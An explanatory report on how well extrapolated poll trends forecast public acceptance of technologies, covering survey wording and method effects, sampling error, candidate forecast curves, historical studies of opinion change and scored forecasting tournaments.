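# How reliably do extrapolated attitude trends predict public acceptance of technologies?

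## What is being forecast when an attitude trend is extended into the future?

Public acceptance of a technology is people's willingness to have it used. Governments and companies try to predict it because a reactor or a new crop takes years to develop, and public opposition can still stop it at the end. Gupta, Fischer and Frewer (2012) give two examples of public opposition in *Socio-psychological determinants of public acceptance of technologies*, a review of 292 papers on ten controversial technologies. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania turned public feeling against nuclear technology, and the introduction of genetically modified (GM) crops to the market set off a dispute that held back their sale in parts of the world.

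Pollsters have asked the public about technologies like these for decades. Extrapolation continues the trend in their past results to estimate where opinion will stand in five or ten years. It takes little effort and needs no theory of why people like or dislike a technology. Gupta and colleagues counted 31 possible influences on acceptance in the research, with perceived risk and trust at the top of the list. Extrapolation uses none of them, only past poll results and their dates.

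### Four things called acceptance

"Acceptance" can refer to several quantities that a forecaster could extend. Stated attitudes are what people tell pollsters. Personal use is whether they use the technology themselves. Purchase is whether they pay for it, which differs from use because many people use technology that an employer or website provides. Political permission is what they let governments and companies do, such as license a plant or build a wind farm near their village.

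Use of a technology and attitudes toward it can move in opposite directions. YouGov (2026), polling for The Economist in February, found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly, while 58% had little or no trust in it. A month later Quinnipiac University, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that use of AI was rising while views of it were becoming more negative. A forecast of "acceptance of AI" that extends the usage figures will therefore rise while one that extends the attitude figures falls, and both could turn out to be right.

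Energy researchers met the same problem with wind power, which was popular in general even though particular wind farms struggled to get built. *Social acceptance of renewable energy innovation*, the introduction to a set of 2006 conference papers, therefore separates socio-political acceptance of the technology and the policies behind it from community acceptance by people who live near a project and market acceptance by potential buyers and investors.

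Following earlier work, Scheer and Sonnberger (2026), in *Addressing “the ones behind”*, classify people by both attitude and action. People with a favourable attitude approve if they do nothing about it and support if they act on it. People with an unfavourable attitude refuse if they do nothing and resist if they act. A poll counts refusers and resisters together, but backlash, meaning a rise in opposition that leads to action such as boycotts, bans, blocked projects or votes, comes only from the resisters. Opposition can stay at 30% for years while a small part of it gets organised, and extrapolating the 30% will not show this.

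Scheer and Sonnberger mainly argue that people who judge a technology are really judging the owners, licensing bodies and regulators who make decisions about it. The paper is conceptual and uses energy cases as illustrations, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But if the argument is even partly right, the public can turn against a technology when it loses trust in the owners or regulators, even if the technology itself hasn't changed. A forecast based on past attitude measurements cannot account for that.

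Even the stated attitude may be more than one quantity. *Conditional Values* (2026) draws on a scale that Schepman and Rodway built in 2020 and used to show that the same person can hold both positive and negative attitudes toward AI. Worry can therefore grow without enthusiasm shrinking, and a single "net support" figure doesn't show which of the two changed.

### Question series and what breaks them

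To measure change, a pollster needs a question series, meaning the same question put in the same words to comparable samples at several dates. Pew Research Center (2026) has a series that asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, and then 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. Pew notes in a footnote that it used a different wording in 2021. Strictly, the series therefore begins in December 2022, and a forecaster who uses the 2021 figure has to argue that the change in wording did not matter.

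The wording of a survey question often changes the answers people give. Pollsters test this by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving each half a different version of the question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide to its own practice, gives examples. In 2005, 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors help them commit suicide. In January 2003, 68% favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned thousands of American casualties. Earlier questions in the interview also affect answers. Pew found that 88% were dissatisfied with the state of the country when it had just asked about President Bush, compared with 78% when it had not.

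Adding a middle option to a survey question can distort a trend just as much. Suzer Gurtekin (2022), in *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys*, notes that in telephone surveys between 11% and 49% of respondents pick a middle answer when the interviewer offers one but would not have volunteered it. If a pollster adds "neither" between two surveys, support and opposition can both drop, and a forecaster who looks at only one of them would mistake the drop for a change in attitudes.

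The third hazard is a change in survey method. Pew Research Center (2015) asked people 60 questions either by telephone or on the web, and the results differed by 5.5 points on average. Pew reports that from 2009 to 2014, just under two-thirds of Americans told its telephone interviewers that gays and lesbians faced a lot of discrimination. In 2014 the web figure was 48%. Pew had interviewed a random half of the sample by phone at the same time, and there the figure was 62%, so the drop came from the method. Without the parallel phone sample, it would have looked like a large shift in opinion. The method made little difference to some other questions, such as approval of the 2010 health care law, which was 48% both ways. Sensitive topics are the most affected, but technology polls are also vulnerable, because people say "don't know" more readily on the phone than on the web, and questions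 about new technologies draw many such answers.

Few long series have escaped a change of method. *How Public Polling Has Changed in the 21st Century* (Kennedy, Popky and Keeter, 2023) found that 61% of national pollsters in the United States used different methods in 2022 than in 2016. Gallup has kept its monthly social surveys on the phone because parallel phone and web tests since 2021 convinced it that switching could disturb many of its historical trends. But *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that fewer people answer the phone every year, and if those who still do differ from the rest, the bias grows while the method appears unchanged.

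### Weakly held opinions

A technically sound series can still contain little information about people's attitudes. For *Middle alternatives revisited*, interviewers in Britain in 2008 asked one group whether the advantages of GM food outweigh its dangers, another how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, and another how satisfied they were with the European Commission. They then asked everyone who chose the neutral answer whether they had an opinion in the middle or no real opinion. On all three questions, between three-quarters and nine-tenths of these people said they had no real opinion. Including "don't know" on the answer card did not reduce the number of people who chose the neutral answer when they had no opinion, and people who said they were interested in the subject did this more often.

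The researchers deliberately chose obscure issues, so the proportions would be lower for a technology that everyone talks about. But new technologies are usually obscure when their attitude series begin.

In this report, a weakly held opinion is an answer that someone gives with little thought because a pollster asked, and might not give again. Such answers are common on political questions generally. When researchers interview the same people twice a few months apart, typically only about half give the same answer both times. The changes mostly cancel out, so the national percentage can look steady even as individuals change their answers. This becomes a problem for forecasters when an accident or a political quarrel gives people a reason to form a view, because the earlier polls are little help in predicting which view they will form.

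### What sampling does to a slope

Even if the series is clean and the opinions are real, the readings will vary because each poll reaches a different sample. If a share p of a population agrees and the pollster draws n people at random, the standard error of the result is √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin of error is 1.96 times that, wide enough to include the true figure in 95 polls out of 100. With 1,000 people and a share near half, the margin is 3.1 points. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a margin of plus or minus 3 points for 1,067 people.

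The change between two polls includes the sampling error of both, so its margin of error is √2 times that of a single poll, or 4.4 points for two polls of 1,000 people. The polls can therefore differ by about 4 points even if nobody has changed their mind.

Real polls have somewhat wider margins of error than simple random samples of the same size because pollsters weight their responses, counting hard-to-reach people more heavily. Statisticians express this loss of precision as the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, reports a design effect of 1.68, which widens the margin from 2.7 points to 3.5. The Center ran the survey in two halves about three weeks apart, each with a margin of about 5 points, so their results would have to differ by about 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

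Margin-of-error formulas also account only for sampling error. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites an analysis of 4,221 late-campaign polls in which the real margin was 6 to 7 points. Some of that extra error is bias that a pollster repeats every time, which cancels out of a trend unless the bias changes over time.

A line fitted to three yearly polls of 1,000 people each has a slope equal to the last reading minus the first, divided by two, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points a year. If the readings are 40%, 44% and 48%, the true rate of increase could be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.2 points a year. Five years after the last poll, the line reaches 68%, with a range of roughly 55% to 81% from sampling error alone. Even if opinion is not changing, three readings will come out in rising or falling order one time in three.

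More readings help. Pew says that two election polls are almost always too few to establish a change, but that several polls moving in the same direction can be good evidence of one, even if each step is within the margin of error. A long series can also mislead, however. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of lecture notes from Duke University, describes simulated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, up or down with equal chance. Many of them show convincing trends and curves that are only the result of chance.

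### Five curves

Let y be the latest reading, b the average change per step (such as a year), h the number of steps ahead, and F a candidate forecast.

- No change: F = y
- Straight line: F = y + b·h
- Damped trend: F = y + b·(φ + φ² + … + φʰ), with φ between 0 and 1
- Logistic: F = C / (1 + e^−(a + g·h)), where C is the ceiling, a = ln(y/(C − y)), and g is the average change in that logarithm per step
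- Reversal: F = y + b·k − c·(h − k) for h greater than k, where the trend turns after k steps and then falls by c points a step

The best forecast for a random walk is no change, and this forecast is harder to beat than it seems. Its typical error grows with the square root of the forecast horizon. If opinion usually moves 3 points in a year, the forecast will typically be off by 6.7 points after five years and 11.6 after fifteen.

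The damped trend keeps the direction but makes each further step a fraction φ of the one before. The sum in brackets comes from OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, part of an online forecasting textbook. The formula gives the no-change forecast when φ is 0 and the straight line when φ is 1. For values in between, the forecast levels off at y + b·φ/(1 − φ). Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested the method on 1,001 series, mostly sales, economic and demographic figures. One step ahead, damping made little difference (an average error of 8.3% with it and 8.7% without). At eighteen steps, the average error was 21.7% with damping and 24.8% with the straight line, because straight lines tend to overshoot at long range. Most of the yearly series had strong trends, however, and there damping brought little gain.

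The logistic curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, fastest halfway to its ceiling, and then flattening as it nears the ceiling. The ceiling is 100% unless there is a reason to set it lower.

These forecasts apply the formulas to an invented series of 40%, 44% and 48%. The damped trend uses φ = 0.8. The reversal comes after two steps, and the series then falls as fast as it had risen.

| Forecast | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
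|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Straight line | 52 | 68 | 88 | 108 |
| Damped trend | 51.2 | 58.8 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.4 | 91.4 |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 51.0 | 57.5 | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Reversal | 52 | 44 | 24 | 4 |

Five steps ahead, the straight line and the S-curve differ by only 0.4 points, too little for a poll of ordinary size to detect. The S-curve is clearly better by fifteen steps, when the line reaches an impossible 108%. A logistic curve is nearly straight between roughly 30% and 70%, and most attitude forecasts start in that range because there is little need to forecast acceptance of a technology that 95% of people already accept. Choosing an S-curve over a line therefore makes almost no practical difference to a five-year forecast that starts there.

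The forecaster has to choose the ceiling, because the data do not determine it. Logistic curves with ceilings of 60% and 100% both pass within a third of a point of all three readings, but five steps out they differ by ten points. The choice has to rest on something else, perhaps a belief that some fixed part of the public will never be persuaded.

Reversal differs from the others because past readings don't supply k, the moment of the turn. It is also easy to announce too early, because a reversal is a change of direction that lasts, and one reading cannot show that. Gallup (2026), in its survey with Bentley University, found that American attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. That could be the turn of a trend or a single low reading.

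### The back-test

Forecasters can find out which curve to trust by fitting each one to the earlier readings and forecasting the later ones. Gardner and McKenzie did this with every series they had. For yearly data, they fitted their models to all but the last six observations, forecast those six, and measured the errors from one to six years ahead.

Long attitude series are too few and too irregular for anything so elaborate, so the back-tests of particular technologies use a simple version. Each uses three or more readings up to a stated cut-off date. The trend is the average yearly change from the first of these readings to the last, measured in points for the straight line and in ln(y/(100 − y)) for the logistic. Three forecasts of a later reading start from the last of these readings: no change, a straight line, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The miss is the forecast minus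 the actual reading, in percentage points, so a positive miss means the forecast was too high. If the invented series had stood at 55% five steps on, no change would have missed by −7 and the other two by about +13 each. A no-change miss of 4 points or less may be only sampling error.

The choice of cut-off date can bias a back-test. Someone who already knows the outcome can end the data just before an accident, so that the straight-line forecast fails, or halfway through a long rise, so that it succeeds. Gardner and McKenzie avoided this by applying one rule to all 1,001 series. A few back-tests on famous technologies, with cut-off dates chosen in hindsight, illustrate what can happen, but they are not a random sample, and averaging their errors would not give an error rate. The choice of series is similarly biased, because pollsters keep asking about technologies that stay controversial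 and tend to drop the question when the argument dies down.

A forecast published in advance is better evidence than a back-test. The forecaster had to commit to a question, a date and a number before knowing the answer, and could not try several curves and report only the one that fitted. Unlike a mechanical curve, such a forecast can also include judgement, for instance that an election or a new product will shift opinion. But published forecasts are much rarer than back-tests, and many are too vague to score.

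## How often do public attitudes move at all, and in what shapes?

How much to trust the no-change forecast depends first on how often opinion moves. Researchers have measured this by collecting many series of repeated survey questions and checking how far the answers shifted. Nearly all of these studies come from the United States. They cover policy and social issues in general, with only a few questions on technology.

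### Small changes and rare swings

Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, gathered 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice since 1935. On 58% of them, opinion moved by less than 6 points, the threshold they used to rule out sampling error. They found 556 significant changes, of which 44% were smaller than 10 points. Only 13% reached 20 points, and those usually took many years. In their first count, in 1982, they found no significant change on about half of 613 questions.

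Quick swings back and forth were rarer still. Page and Shapiro counted a question as fluctuating if opinion made two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or three within four years. Of 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to show this, 31 (18%) fluctuated.

They also took 80 questions that pollsters repeated after a few weeks or months, and found that the first result explained 85% of the variation in the second. This is weaker support for the no-change forecast than it seems, because much of it only reflects that some policies are popular and others are not. If the results had a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the unexplained 15% would still leave a typical error of nearly 8 points.

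The 58% figure also doesn't give forecasters the probability that opinion will stay still over the next five years, because it mixes questions repeated after weeks with questions repeated after many years.

Page and Shapiro could attribute nearly all the significant changes to major events, gradual changes in society, and new information, especially television reports of what experts, commentators and popular presidents had said. Recessions, for example, reduced support for spending on the space programme. But they explained the changes afterwards, and a forecaster would have had to predict the recession.

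### Longer series show more movement

The General Social Survey (GSS) is the main source for longer comparisons, because the research organisation NORC has used it to ask national samples of American adults the same questions since 1972. *Conservative Weather in a Liberalizing Climate* (Davis, 1979) examines 160 GSS items that appeared in at least four surveys between 1972 and 1977. About half were constant, or changed too little for samples of 1,500 to detect. Another quarter may have been changing, but sampling error could also explain the differences. The remaining quarter clearly changed, and 44% of those items, or roughly 18 of the 160, fitted a straight line. Slightly more than a third of the items that clearly changed had no significant direction.

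One of the items that changed without warning concerned a technology, space exploration. The share of Americans who thought the country spent too much on it was 58%, 61%, 58% and 60% from 1973 to 1976, then fell to 49% in 1977 and 47% in 1978. In a back-test, forecasts of the 1978 figure from the first four readings are 14 points too high assuming no change and 15 points too high using either a straight line or a logistic curve. Davis chose to discuss this item because it was among the most volatile.

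Over longer periods, few series stay constant. Smith (1989), in *Liberal and Conservative Trends in the United States Since World War II*, assembled 455 series on issues that divide liberals from conservatives, with an average of eight readings over fifteen years. Smith first tested whether all the readings in a series could be sampling variation around one constant value. If they could not, the next test was whether they fitted a straight line. If they strayed too far from the line, a last test asked whether the line still described them significantly better than a constant did. The results were:

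- constant: 9.7%
- straight line: 24.4%
- a general direction, but with significant departures from the line: 54.7%
- change with no consistent direction: 11.2%

Smith's constant share seems to be so much lower than Davis's half mainly because Smith's series ran about three times as long, which gives small yearly changes time to add up. Smith also left out issues that don't divide liberals from conservatives, and these may move less.

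Where there was a trend, it averaged about 1.3 points a year. At that speed opinion moves 6.5 points in five years, which two ordinary polls can only just detect, and 13 points in ten. Most long trends are probably slower, because Smith found that short series with few readings had an outsized effect on the average. Dislike of Senator Joseph McCarthy grew by 6.7 points a year in a series that ran only from 1953 to 1955, a rate that would add 67 points over a decade. Willingness to let an atheist give a speech grew by 1.0 point a year from 1954 to 1987.

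Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, studied 283 items from GSS data up to 2018, each asked at least four times over at least twenty years. All 283 showed statistically significant change, either within generations or between them, but with as many as 64,000 interviews per item, even a tiny drift is significant. Attitudes on some of the most disputed subjects changed relatively little. Abortion ranked 237th of the 283 for amount of change and gun regulation 251st, while legalising marijuana ranked 11th.

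### How often a trend reverses

Smith also gives the closest thing to a base rate for reversals. Of 126 series with a clear direction before 1974, 46 (36.5%) reversed afterwards. This figure is probably too high, because Smith chose 1974 after seeing that the general liberal movement had levelled off around then, and because some of the reversed trends rested on few readings, so chance could have flipped them. Reversals also clustered by subject, with all six abortion questions reversing but only one question on race or the role of women.

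A forecast can be badly wrong when a trend reverses, as support for legalising marijuana did in the United States. Hout reports that 20% of Americans wanted to legalise it in 1973 and 17% in 1987. A line through those two figures reaches about 10% in 2018, when the actual figure was 67%.

### Cohort replacement

Cohort replacement is the first of two mechanisms that give trends their shape. A birth cohort is everyone born in the same span of years. If younger cohorts hold different views from older ones and keep them as they age, the national average changes as older people die and younger people reach adulthood, even if nobody changes their mind.

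In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues calculated the share of each cohort that took the strongest pro-equality position on a survey question, asked from 1972 to 2008, about whether women should have an equal role with men or stay in the home. The table uses their figures in a worked example, which assumes that four cohorts each make up a quarter of the adult population and that the youngest replaces the oldest over sixteen years.

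| Born | Full equality | Share of adults, 1992 | Share of adults, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911–26 | 30.0% | 25% | 0% |
| 1927–42 | 37.2% | 25% | 25% |
| 1943–58 | 46.8% | 25% | 25% |
| 1959–74 | 51.0% | 25% | 25% |
| 1975–90 | 62.3% | 0% | 25% |
| All adults | | 41.3% | 49.3% |

Replacing 25% of the population with newcomers whose support is 32.3 points higher than that of the people they replace raises the average by 8 points (0.25 × 32.3), or half a point a year. The example slightly exaggerates the effect because the pollsters interviewed the youngest cohort only in later years, when support was higher in every cohort.

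A forecaster can make this calculation in advance, since the people who will be adults in sixteen years are already alive and demographers know roughly how many older people will die. The uncertain part is what the new adults will think. Suppose people born after 1974 had been no more in favour of equality than those born just before them, at 51%. Average support would then rise from 41% to 47%, 50% and 51% at sixteen-year intervals and level off, which is a damped trend. Something like this did happen. Hout found that attitudes to the roles of men and women differed strongly between cohorts born up to the mid-1960s and hardly at all between later ones.

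Cohort replacement can also shift opinion only slowly. Concern about AI in Pew's series rose 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, a change that would take 28 years at half a point a year. When opinion moves much faster than about a point a year, people must be changing their minds, and age differences in the polls are little help in predicting where it will go next.

Other forces can offset cohort replacement even in series where it works well. Davis (2011), in *A Generation of Attitude Trends among U.S. Households*, compared 43 attitudes in 1972–76 with the same attitudes in 2006–08. On average, they became more liberal by 6.6 units, each close to a percentage point. Cohort replacement added 8.5 and rising education added 2.6, but everything else that happened in those decades subtracted 4.5. A forecaster who knew the cohort and education effects exactly, but nothing about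 the rest, would have predicted a rise of about 11. Davis had earlier called the slow generational movement the climate of opinion and the shorter-term movement its weather.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* compares surveys from several countries and reports that most attitudes changed little over the period studied, most clearly in countries such as Mexico and South Africa. It also reports that the replacement of older generations by younger ones matters more for change on subjects people find hard to discuss. People discuss most new technologies fairly freely, which is one reason to expect them to change their minds about these technologies faster than generations turn over.

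### Thermostatic response

The second mechanism produces cycles. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995 that the public behaves like someone adjusting a thermostat. When government does more of something, people want less of it, and when it does less, they want more.

Coggins and colleagues show how this can happen while every individual's opinion stays fixed. In a simple example, policy runs from 0 (left) to 100 (right). Democrats set it at 30 and Republicans at 70. A third of voters want policy to the left of 30, a third between 30 and 70, and a third to the right of 70. A pollster asks whether government should do more or less than it does now.

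1. Under a Democratic president, policy is at 30. The left third says "more". The middle and right thirds say "less", so 33% want more government.
2. A Republican wins and policy moves to 70. The left third still says "more" and the right third still says "less".
3. The middle third now finds policy too far to the right, so it switches to "more". The poll now shows 67% wanting more government.
4. When a Democrat wins again, the figure returns to 33%.

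In practice, policy changes gradually and many people say the current level is about right, so these jumps become a slow wave. If the parties alternate in power every 8 to 12 years, opinion swings on the same schedule.

The mechanism most directly affects answers to questions about whether government should do more or less than it does now. Fewer people may say yes to "Should government spend more on solar power?" because spending has already risen, even if they like solar power as much as ever. Forecasters should check the wording of a series before extending it.

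Researchers disagree about what the public reacts to. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka found that it responds to actual changes in spending. Coggins and colleagues think most people don't follow spending closely enough to do this, and instead assume that government expands under a Democratic president and shrinks under a Republican one. The disagreement matters for forecasting because spending plans are often public years ahead, but the next president's party is not known.

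The thermostatic idea can also be made to fit almost any history of opinion. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* reports that American opinion became more conservative on abortion during Ronald Reagan's presidency and more liberal in the 1990s, and suggests a thermostatic reaction to the rhetoric of the 1980s and to Supreme Court rulings. But if people react to the president's party, they should have become more liberal under Reagan, a Republican. If the trigger can be different each time, the idea is of little use for predicting the next change in opinion.

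### Three kinds of issue

Coggins, Stimson and two colleagues tried to establish which pattern each issue follows. They took 364 survey questions that pollsters had asked a total of 7,693 times, grouped them by policy area, and combined each group into a yearly index of how liberal the public was. This gave 66 usable series. They sorted 34 of these, each covering more than 30 years, by whether the parties regularly took opposite sides. To test whether opinion behaves like a thermostat, they measured how far it moved on average each year toward or away from the president's party.

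*Partisan issues* (21 series, including taxation, health and gun control) are those on which the parties regularly disagree. Opinion moved away from the president's party in 20 of the 21, and about half of these results were statistically significant. Opinion typically moved by 0.4 to 0.8 points a year.

On *nonpartisan issues*, the parties usually agree or clash only briefly. None of the 10 series in this group, which include education, crime, NASA spending, and science and technology, showed a significant thermostatic response.

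Attitudes on *cultural-shift issues* (3 series, covering the rights of black Americans, women, and gay people) moved in one direction for decades, by 3.5 to 6.8 points every ten years. Both cohort replacement and people changing their minds contributed.

*The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, a later book by the same team (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues), finds no long-term change in opinion on partisan and nonpartisan issues, which is roughly where it was fifty years earlier.

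On a partisan issue, a no-change forecast is more accurate than a straight-line forecast once the other party takes the White House. Suppose opinion rises by 5 points during one party's eight years and falls by 5 during the other's. A straight-line forecast made at the turning point would be off by 10 points eight years later, and a no-change forecast would be off by 5. A forecast of the long-run average would do better than either. On cultural-shift issues, straight-line forecasts worked for decades, while the error of a no-change forecast would have kept growing.

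Public opinion on nonpartisan issues, which probably include most technologies at first, does move, but with no trend to extend and no known regular pattern. The averages and test statistics that Coggins and colleagues report imply that the NASA index typically changed by about 3.5 points from one year to the next and the science and technology index by about 5.4, compared with about 2 for taxation and 1.6 for health. Some of the larger movement is noise, because the NASA and science and technology indexes average fewer questions.

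The three-way classification is hard to use for forecasting because a forecaster has to classify an issue before the trend has happened. Coggins and colleagues admit that their sorting was partly subjective, though they say they did not let the test results decide it. Cultural-shift issues are the hardest to identify in advance, because the clearest sign that an issue belongs in that group is that opinion on it has already moved in one direction for decades. An issue can also change groups when political parties take sides on it, which is one way that support for a technology can reverse.

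### Do these patterns hold for new technologies?

Most of the differences between new technologies and these issues make forecasting harder. One is that new technologies have short survey series. A technology with four or five yearly readings is like Davis's 160 items, half of which looked constant after five years of data, while another quarter remained undecided.

Attitudes toward new technologies also have little generational history. Cohorts had decades to diverge in their views on sex or race, but a new technology reaches every age group within a few years. A gap between young and old in the first polls may reflect age, in which case it will close as the young get older. Cohorts can differ strongly in how much they use a technology, though that doesn't show that their attitudes differ. Hout found that each cohort born from 1918 to 1966 used computers more than the one before, and that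 use also rose within cohorts after 2000.

Technologies also change while pollsters ask about them. An abortion question described much the same act in 2018 as in 1972, but the products that "artificial intelligence" refers to change even when the question's wording doesn't. Steady answers about AI could therefore result from two opposite changes that cancel out.

Views of familiar technologies barely moved between two early surveys. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) reports interviews with 980 Californians in 1972, and with 472 of the same people plus a fresh sample of 316 in 1974. The share who thought cars had made life better was 73% in the first survey and 72% in the second. For the space programme, the share rose from 61% to 65%, which is within sampling error. The atomic bomb was the exception, with a fall from 49% to 26%. Part of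 that fall came from people moving to the middle of the scale, and the bomb's average rating fell only from 3.6 to 3.1.

They also asked about twelve technologies that were still in development or not yet in wide use, and rated support from −3 to +3. The ranking hardly changed in two years, with urban rail first and computerised data banks on the public last both times. But approval fell for eight of the twelve. Data banks dropped from −0.79 to −1.38, and drugs to control the behaviour of mentally ill people went from mild approval (0.30) to mild disapproval (−0.23). Only solar and nuclear power gained support, in a period that included the energy crisis of winter 1973. Davis found the same pattern in the GSS spending questions, where the order of priorities was nearly identical in 1973 and 1978 although support for many of them had shifted. It seems easier to forecast how technologies will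 rank in popularity than how popular any of them will be.

La Porte and Metlay also found signs that many of these opinions were weakly held. On average, about 30% of respondents gave an opinion on a given future technology while unsure of both its benefits and its harms. For solar power, people who were unsure of the benefits but certain of harm rated it about two points lower on a seven-point scale than some who were unsure of both. This compares different people at one time, so it doesn't prove that unsure people's ratings would fall that far if an accident or a campaign convinced them of harm.

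Between 1972 and 1974, opinions on several of the twelve technologies also became more closely tied to age, education and political ideology. La Porte and Metlay therefore expected more political conflict over technology, with each side able to call on its existing allies. The second sample was small, so it is uncertain how much these ties strengthened.

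## How accurate have published forecasts of attitudes been?

The largest set of scored attitude forecasts comes from two tournaments that began in 2020, in which social scientists predicted American opinion and mood over a year. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), which ran them, reports the results in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*.

### The tournaments

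The organisers gave each team monthly American data from January 2017 to March 2020 and asked for a forecast of every month from May 2020 to April 2021. Teams could enter as many as they liked of twelve series:

- Three on well-being: life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion, which the organisers estimated from the language people used on Twitter
- Three on politics: support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and polarization, meaning the gap between Republican and Democratic approval ratings
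- Six on bias: explicit and implicit bias against Asian Americans, against African Americans, and against women having careers

Explicit bias is the bias people report when asked, while implicit bias is measured with timed tests, such as whether someone pairs pleasant words with one group faster than with another. The bias data came from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take these tests.

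In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts, and the organisers asked 802 members of the American public to forecast the same series using the same data. In November 2020 the organisers supplied six more months of data and ran a second tournament covering the remaining six months. In that tournament, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts.

The scientists' forecasts were compared with three deliberately crude mechanical benchmarks: the average of the past data, a random walk with steps drawn at random from past changes, and a straight line fitted to a randomly chosen stretch of the history. A plain no-change forecast or a sensibly fitted line would probably have done better, so beating these benchmarks was not strong evidence of forecasting skill.

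To compare series on different scales, the organisers used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average size of a forecast's errors by the average size of the month-to-month changes in the past data. Suppose the past monthly readings are 50, 52, 51, 53 and 52. The changes are 2, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.5. A team forecasts 52 for each of the next three months, and the actual readings are 53, 55 and 54. The errors are 1, 3 and 2, which average 2, so the MASE is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3.

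A MASE of 1 means that the forecast missed by as much as the series normally moves in a month. That is hard to achieve when forecasting a year ahead. On a random walk, where errors grow with the horizon, even the best possible forecast would have an average MASE of about 2.4 over twelve months and 1.8 over six. The Collaborative's benchmark for a respectable score was 1.76, the median in an earlier large forecasting competition.

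### How the scientists did

In the first tournament, the scientists were significantly more accurate than all three crude benchmarks in only one of the twelve series, explicit bias about women and careers. Average scores ranged from about 1.0 for the easiest series to 5.9 for the hardest.

The scientists did better in the second tournament, beating all three benchmarks in five of the twelve series. Four of these were on racial bias and one was on implicit bias about women and careers. On polarization, however, the straight line had about half the scientists' error.

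The scientists also did little better than the public. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly in eight of the twelve series. The scientists were more accurate on life satisfaction, polarization and the two measures of bias about women and careers, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. Even the top five forecasts, picked out afterwards, had a larger error than a simple linear regression about half the time.

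The errors did not grow with the forecast horizon, whereas on a random walk they would. In the first tournament, the average MASE was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six. Many series jumped when the pandemic began and then drifted back toward their old level. Most forecasters had started from the last few readings before the jump, so they missed it and were more accurate once it had faded. A forecast that extended the jump would have been more accurate at first and less accurate later.

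New data improved accuracy more than a shorter horizon did. Teams that entered both tournaments forecast November 2020 to April 2021 twice. Their error (MASE) for those months fell from 2.54 in their spring forecasts to 1.99 in the forecasts they made after seeing the summer's data.

### Which methods did better

About half the forecasts came from statistical models of past data, and around 40% from theory or intuition alone. The forecasts that used past data were more accurate in both tournaments, and those based on theory or intuition alone were not significantly more accurate in any series. In the first tournament, the forecasts that ignored past data were no better than the public's.

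Among the statistical models, simple ones were more accurate than complex ones. Accounting for the expected course of the pandemic, or considering how events might have gone differently, did not significantly improve accuracy. This gives some support to extrapolation, because the better teams did roughly that, extending past data with simple methods. It gives less support to extending a trend, since simple methods also include using the historical average and assuming no change.

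Teams were slightly more accurate if they had members who had published on the subject or entered forecasting tournaments before, but each factor explained only about 1% of the variation in scores. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Forecasts that reach the public often come from people without the relevant experience. PsyPost (2023) reports that early in the pandemic, psychologists in the media often predicted social changes outside their area of expertise.

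Some series were also harder to forecast than others, whoever did the forecasting. Errors tended to be larger for series that had fluctuated more in the past, and differences between series accounted for most of the explained variation in accuracy. So the first thing to check, before choosing a curve, is probably how far an attitude series usually moves between readings.

### Objections to the test

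The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year to forecast. The MASE scores are certainly too harsh on the forecasters, because they divide errors made in the pandemic by the changes of calmer years. But the benchmarks were tested in the same pandemic, and the scientists still rarely beat them. The organisers had also chosen subjects on which theories of disease and isolation should have helped. The tournaments can't rule out that social scientists would do better in normal times.

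The tournaments' short horizon matters more for technology. A typical trend of about one point a year is too small to distinguish from noise over twelve months, but it can exceed the noise over ten years. The teams also had only about three years of past data, too little to tell a trend from a temporary drift. The tournaments therefore show that experts add little to simple methods when forecasting one year ahead, but they don't show which simple method is most accurate over ten years.

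The organisers could only use subjects with monthly data, and half their series came from one website. Three series measured mood rather than attitudes, and none of the twelve concerned a technology.

### Same-sex marriage

In April 2009 Nate Silver, an American statistician known for election forecasts, published a much longer-range forecast, giving the year in which each state would vote against a ban on same-sex marriage. According to *Predicting the future of marriage equality* (Batchelder, 2009), the last states to do so would be Kentucky, South Carolina, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Arkansas, Alabama and Mississippi, some time in the 2020s.

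Silver revised the model in 2013. He used 2008 exit polls from three states to identify more than a dozen characteristics associated with support for or opposition to same-sex marriage, then used those characteristics to estimate support in every other state (Wilson 2014, *Marriage of Necessity*). He then projected each state forward, assuming that national support would keep rising by 1.5 points a year as it had in the recent past, according to the local news site Davis Vanguard. His figures for California rose from 48.6% in 2008 to 54.6% in 2012, 60.4% in 2016 and 66.1% in 2020. He projected that a majority of voters would support same-sex marriage in 32 states by 2016 and in 44 by 2020.

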